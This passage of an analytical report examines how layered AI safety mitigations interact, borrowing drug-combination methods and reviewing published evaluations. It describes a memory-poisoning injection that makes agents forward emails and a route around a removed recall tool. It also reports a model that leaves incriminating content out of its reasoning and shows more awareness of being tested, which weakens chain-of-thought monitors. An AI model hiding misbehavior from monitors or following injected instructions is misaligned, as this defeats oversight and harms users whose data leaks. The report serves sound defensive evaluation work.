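Dose-based methods need a dose-response curve that only rises or only falls, and some mitigations don't have one. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering two small Qwen models toward refusal worked best at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5. At larger values, refusals of harmful requests fell almost to zero. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the fall may be due to broken text rather than harmful answers. But *Chain of Risk* (2026), which graded the safety of the answers, also found that steering worked best at a strength of 2.0 and helped less at 2.5.

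If a mitigation's benefit peaks at some strength and then falls, a harmless overlap can look like a conflict. Suppose two teams each add the same steering pattern with a coefficient of 0.4. Either addition helps alone, but their combined coefficient of 0.8 may be past the peak. An on-off test would then show a reversal, and the developer might permanently remove one of them. Under Loewe additivity, the result is better explained as too much of a single mitigation, which halving both coefficients would fix. The combination index is still hard to calculate because two different coefficients can produce the same refusal rate.

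Some mitigations don't reach the target at any tested strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures the coefficient each steering pattern needs to raise refusals by 10 percentage points. If a pattern fails to do so at any coefficient up to 20, the study records only that the required coefficient is above 20. An evaluator can then put a limit on that mitigation's term in the index but can't calculate it.

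Drugs also have a physical unit of dose. The index doesn't need the same unit for both mitigations, since each term divides one dose of a mitigation by another dose of the same mitigation. An evaluator could therefore measure one mitigation in training examples and the other by its steering coefficient. A common unit is necessary only for comparing total side effects. False refusals can serve as that unit, but they don't measure protection across different systems. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between false refusals and harmful compliance across 21 models. An evaluator can therefore use the false refusal rate as a dose only when adjusting one mitigation and keeping the rest of the system fixed.

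The most serious difference is that attackers adapt deliberately. Bacteria also evolve resistance to drugs, but attackers can study a particular filter and search for its weaknesses. Once they find a way around it, a stricter threshold may add false refusals without stopping any more attacks, and an index measured earlier no longer applies. The evaluator can search for new attacks at each setting, but this is expensive even for 11 settings.

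The effect of varying a mitigation's strength is harder to measure when defenses are strong, because adaptive attacks succeed too rarely to fit a curve. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's production system and found one serious vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues made their finer comparisons between classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, so the attackers could not adapt to a change in the threshold.

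## Which of these methods do current evaluations use?

AI developers publish tests of single layers and of the full stack, but rarely of the combinations in between, so readers usually can't tell whether the layers of a deployed system interact. Independent researchers have tested more combinations, mostly on small open models.

A result may be missing because nobody ran the test or because nobody published it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes an internal report on the model's safeguards but omits details that could help attackers. In the table below, "no" means the study's design rules the test out, and "unclear" means someone may have run the test without publishing it. "Calculable" means readers can work out the interaction from published rates.

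| Evaluation | Stacks tested | Interaction against a baseline | Strength or order varied | Fresh attacks on the full stack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra | Single layers, full stack | Unclear | Two refusal settings | Yes | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers | Single layers, pairs, full stack | Unclear | Weights within a pair | Yes | Yes |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | None, single layers, some pairs, full stack | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
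| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | None, each method, both | Yes | Order of later tasks only | Unclear | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues, *Defenses at Odds* | None, single defenses, pairs | Calculable | Order | No | Unclear |
| Luo and Han | None, single layers, several combinations | Calculable | Order | Unclear | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | None, each mitigation, both | Calculable | No | Yes | Unclear |
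| Yang | Single layers, with stacks calculated from them | Overlap only | Size of one rule list | No | Unclear |
| Maiorano | None, two partial stacks, full stack | No | No | No | Unclear |
| *Injection-Execution Dissociation* | None, single defenses | No | No | No | Task completion only |

Only two of the ten evaluations clearly compute an interaction, and both use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The companies with the strongest stacks have published less about how their layers combine. The table leaves out Google DeepMind and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews other people's evidence.

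### OpenAI tests the layers and the stack on different attacks

To test Astra's refusal training, OpenAI attacked the model without its production safeguards. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of cybersecurity attacks and at least 97.3% of biology attacks. OpenAI then tested the model together with its safeguards, using known jailbreaks, automated searches for new ones, and four outside red-teaming companies. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations against them. The outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

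The attacks and the measures of success were different, so subtracting one set of results from the other doesn't show what the classifiers add. The false refusal rates are also hard to compare because they come from different requests. On OpenAI's own harmless biology requests, the model alone refused 2.2%. On a different collection run by SecureBio, an outside evaluator, the safeguarded system refused 4.7%. The classifiers might account for the difference, or SecureBio's requests might look more dangerous. OpenAI could find out by running both configurations on both collections.

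OpenAI tries to keep its layers from missing the same attacks by training biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, but the safeguards summary includes no figure for how much their misses overlap. OpenAI may already have some of the data needed to calculate this, because the outside testers received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. It would also need the later layers' decisions on attacks that an earlier layer had already blocked.

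OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter refusal setting for accounts that seem risky. In cybersecurity, it also gives the monitors more context for these accounts. The effects of the two changes therefore can't be separated by comparing these accounts with others.

### One safeguard on four models

OpenAI comes closer to a four-cell table in its tests of AI agents doing office work. It ran four models with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused a harmful outcome the user had not intended, such as leaking data or making an unauthorized payment.

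| Model | Without policy | With policy | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 88% |

The policy removes more than half of the bad outcomes for the three older models but only about an eighth for Astra. If moving from Sol to Astra and adding the policy were independent mitigations, the Bliss baseline would predict a bad-outcome rate of about 1.4% for Astra with the policy. The measured rate is 3.0%, about twice that, so the combination is antagonistic by this baseline.

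This doesn't mean the policy interferes with Astra's training. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the policy may mostly repeat what the model already learned. The remaining failures may also be cases that neither the training nor the policy can prevent. A task-by-task record would help show whether the policy causes new failures. Sol and Astra also differ in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a single mitigation.

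OpenAI writes that the policy reduced Astra's rate further, but the published table has no sample sizes or confidence intervals. If tasks are independent, an evaluator would need about 30,000 in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 3.4% to 3.0%. The data exfiltration rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5% with the policy, which could also easily be chance. The policy may still be worth keeping, since unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

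### Fewer flags can mean a weaker monitor

OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified the misbehavior by judging the models' chains of thought, but it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

Astra also has much more control over its reasoning than earlier models. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, so the very low figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking is a poor guide to newer models.

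If the judge catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's, flags will fall by more than misbehavior does. For example, with invented catch rates of 80% for Sol's serious misbehavior and 60% for Astra's, a 53% drop in flags would correspond to a 37% drop in serious misbehavior. Astra also did much better in the office tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. To measure its size, OpenAI would need to check a sample of unflagged tasks from both models using evidence other than the models' reasoning.

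Another possible problem is that models recognize the tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.56% for Sol. OpenAI checked this for a related model, GPT-6 Sol, by removing every task in which any of the three models mentioned being evaluated. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that openly stated awareness doesn't explain GPT-6 Sol's improvement, but the check can't rule out unstated awareness.

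### Anthropic offers one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. An evaluator could run the same attacks on both to measure what Fable's extra safeguards add.

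This comparison would cover only two of the four combinations of refusal training and safeguards. Both versions have the same training, so the comparison would show the effect of the safeguards on a model that already refuses many harmful requests. To find out whether refusal training and the safeguards interact, Anthropic would also have to test a version of the model without refusal training, with and without the safeguards. There are also several safeguards, so the evaluator would have to switch them on and off separately to find a conflict between them.

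Anthropic changes the strength of its safeguards in production. In August, it made Fable 5's biology classifiers less restrictive, but they still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). An update like this is a good opportunity to test the old and new settings on the same model with the same attacks. Comparing Fable 5 with a later release would be less informative because both the model and its safeguards may have changed.

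The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how well offline monitoring works, on sandboxes and blocking classifiers, and on what Anthropic chose to redact. Because this version is redacted, the lack of an interaction test in it would not show that Anthropic never ran one. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty without revealing how its safeguards work, for instance by stating which combinations it tested and whether any performed worse than a stack with fewer safeguards.

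### Guidance accepts separate tests

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough. The evidence can come from red-teaming either the full set of safeguards or individual components. The institute also wants third parties to gather or review evidence, which could help when developers can't publish their results.

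The AI Security Institute's example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, relies more heavily on separate tests. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. The developer in the example instead tests components separately and combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Another model then estimates how much this delay would deter real-world misuse.

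Any method of combining separate test results needs a baseline model, which is a rule for how the components' effects combine. Suppose attackers need 40 hours to get past the model's refusals and 60 hours to get past a classifier. If they have to solve the two problems separately, the stack takes 100 hours to beat. If the same trick works on both, it might take only 60. It could take far more than 100 hours if the tricks that get past the model's refusals are the ones that trigger the classifier. A developer who uses the 100-hour estimate in a safety case should check it by having at least a few teams attack the assembled stack.

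The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test mitigations individually and as integrated systems. Individual tests help them find weaknesses earlier and make targeted improvements, while combined tests can reveal vulnerabilities that arise even when each component works correctly alone. Developers can run both kinds of test without testing any pair of mitigations together on its own.

### Two studies that stop before pairs

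Maiorano's simulated servers had 40 successful attack findings with no defenses, 25 with a refusal filter, 6 with usage limits and none with the full stack. The test program sent requests faster than the server's limit of five per second, so the server rejected many of them regardless of content. This made the usage limits look stronger than the filter overall. They also looked as strong as the filter against jailbreaks, which they can't recognize, because each defense left no successful jailbreak findings. In a separate test with 60 attack prompts sent more slowly, the usage limits blocked none.

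Maiorano acknowledges that the design can't separate interactions from additive effects. For example, usage limits might make the filter more effective by slowing an attacker who tries many rewordings. Maiorano proposes measuring interactions with a full factorial experiment, or with a fractional factorial or Plackett-Burman design if there are many defenses. A Plackett-Burman design would be a poor choice for this purpose because it can't identify which pair interacts.

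A full factorial would be feasible here, since the full stack's six controls make 64 combinations. Each test took about 90 seconds and up to four ran at once, so one pass through all 64 would take about 24 minutes. Finding attacks that no single control stops completely would be harder.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack's defenses. The system blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of reworded ones, the same as the filter without a real model. Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. But the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the system returned an error code or the filter's standard refusal message, so it may have missed refusals in Gemini's own words. Testing Gemini without the filter, and grading what it wrote, would show more clearly whether its safety training had an effect.

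#### Memory attacks

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* tests an attack in which a malicious document tells an AI agent to forward emails to an outside address. The agent saves the instruction in its long-term memory and may follow it in a later session. The main experiment tested nine models with no defense and with each of six defenses, using 40 attack runs per combination. In the seven models that gave reproducible results, the attack succeeded almost every time with no defense, every time with five of the defenses, and never with the sixth, which removed the agent's tool for recalling memories.

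The study didn't test any pairs of defenses, but its results suggest one worth trying. In a separate test, three other models got around the missing recall tool by finding the malicious document again, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. The small classifiers that screened retrieved documents had failed to flag this document, but three frontier models recognized it as malicious. Removing the recall tool and using a frontier model to screen documents might therefore block both routes. A four-cell experiment could test this prediction.

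The study also shows that a striking reversal can be misleading. With the model QwQ-32B, the attack succeeded in none of 40 runs without a defense and in all 40 with the recall tool removed. The reversal disappeared after the software running the model was restarted. All 40 runs had used the same software session with randomness turned off, so they were closer to repeated copies of one result than to 40 independent tests.

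The paper therefore attributes an effect to a defense only if the undefended result reproduces in different environments and the defended and undefended agents behave alike before the defense activates. Evaluators should apply the same rule to interactions between defenses.

### The "safety polypharmacy" hypothesis

In medicine, polypharmacy means taking many drugs at once, usually five or more. Failure-First, a research group that tests AI systems for failures, proposes that AI safety mitigations have a similar problem. Its hypothesis is that there is some number of mitigations, $N^*$, beyond which adding another makes a system more vulnerable overall. If $B$ is the protection that the next mitigation adds and $R$ is the new risk it creates, including through interactions, then

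$$B > R \ \text{ when } N < N^*, \qquad B < R \ \text{ when } N \ge N^*$$

The hypothesis is untested. Failure-First supports the analogy with figures showing that harmful drug reactions affect about 4% to 6% of hospital patients taking two to four drugs and 25% to 35% of those taking ten or more. These figures don't isolate the effect of drug interactions, because sicker patients tend to take more drugs.

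Failure-First makes three predictions. Vulnerability should fall and then rise as developers add mitigations. For at least some pairs of mitigations, using both should cause more harm than the sum of the harms from each alone. Models with more safety training should be especially vulnerable to attacks that demand a rigid output format, such as computer code, because producing the format may bypass the model's reasoning about safety.

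Some results fit the last prediction. Failure-First reports success rates of 24% to 42% for such attacks on three frontier models, compared with less than 10% for standard attacks. But these models also refuse standard requests more often, which alone would widen the gap. In another test, adding safety instructions to a model raised the breach rate from 0% to 100%, but each condition had only five trials.

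#### The planned experiment

The group plans to build up a Llama 3 model in six levels:

1. a base model with no safety training
2. training to follow instructions
3. training on human preferences
4. a safety prompt
5. instructions to comply with a required format
6. an output classifier

Each level includes everything from the previous levels. With 30 attempts for each of five attack types, the experiment would need 900 attempts and cost about \$54.

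This design could show that vulnerability rises at some step, but not that an interaction caused the rise. If breaches increased when the format instructions were added, those instructions might be harmful on their own. They also aren't really a safety mitigation, and Failure-First already predicts that demanding a rigid format weakens refusals, so a rise at that step would be little evidence about the effects of having too many safeguards. The final step, which adds the output classifier, can't reveal much harm because the classifier only blocks outputs.

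Chance could also produce an apparent turning point. With a breach rate near 30% and 30 attempts per level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Failure-First's criterion for refuting the strong form of the hypothesis is that vulnerability falls at every level for every attack type. That requires 25 separate falls, so random variation could easily prevent refutation even if the hypothesis were wrong.

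A factorial experiment would be more informative. An evaluator could start from the model trained to follow instructions and test all 16 combinations of the four later additions, with each switched on or off. The output classifier could be applied to saved answers, so only eight combinations would need new answers. With the same number of attempts per combination and at the same price, this would take 1,200 attempts and cost about \$72, although estimating the interactions reliably would take many more attempts.

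#### Weaknesses that Failure-First admits

Failure-First acknowledges that there may be no single threshold, because the best number of mitigations could depend on the model, the attack and which mitigations are used. This objection is serious, since two layers that rewrite prompts could interfere with each other more than ten simple filters would. The group also notes that drug interactions have specific molecular mechanisms that may have no equivalent in AI, and that outsiders can't remove safety training from proprietary models.

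Most of the supporting evidence comes from Failure-First itself, and some of it relies on inaccurate AI graders. One was 15% accurate, and another wrongly flagged 30.8% of harmless cases. For now, the hypothesis justifies testing combinations of safeguards but not limiting their number.

### What cancer drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators already expect companies to show what each part of a combination contributes. In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on new combinations of cancer drugs, including combinations of two experimental drugs. It favors factorial trials, which compare the combination with its individual drugs, and discusses using other evidence when a full factorial trial isn't feasible. The guidance would not be legally binding even in final form.

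A similar expectation would suit AI safeguards. A developer with seven layers could test the full stack and the seven stacks that each lack one layer, which takes eight tests instead of the 128 needed to cover every combination. If removing a layer didn't change the breach rate, the developer would have to justify keeping it. If a test wasn't feasible, the developer would have to say so and offer other evidence. This would also show which tests the developer hadn't run and which it had run but not published.

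Showing that each part contributes doesn't rule out interactions between the parts. In the first example of refusal training and rewriting, combined breach rates of 35% and 25% are both antagonistic under Bliss, but only 35% would fail the contribution test. The test would therefore catch reversals, but passing it wouldn't justify multiplying miss rates in a safety argument.

AI developers could test combinations of mitigations more thoroughly than drug companies can test combinations of drugs. Cancer researchers can't ethically give patients a treatment they expect to be inferior, and each patient can usually receive only one of the treatments being compared. An AI evaluator can attack an unprotected model in a secure setting and run the same attack on every combination. Many AI tests also take minutes instead of years.

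Other parts of drug regulation would transfer less well. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, but developers update models and classifiers often, so a layer's contribution can change within months. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so a result from a fixed set of attacks may not last. A layer that contributes nothing while the others work may become essential when one fails. A regulator should therefore let developers justify a backup layer by testing it with another layer switched off.
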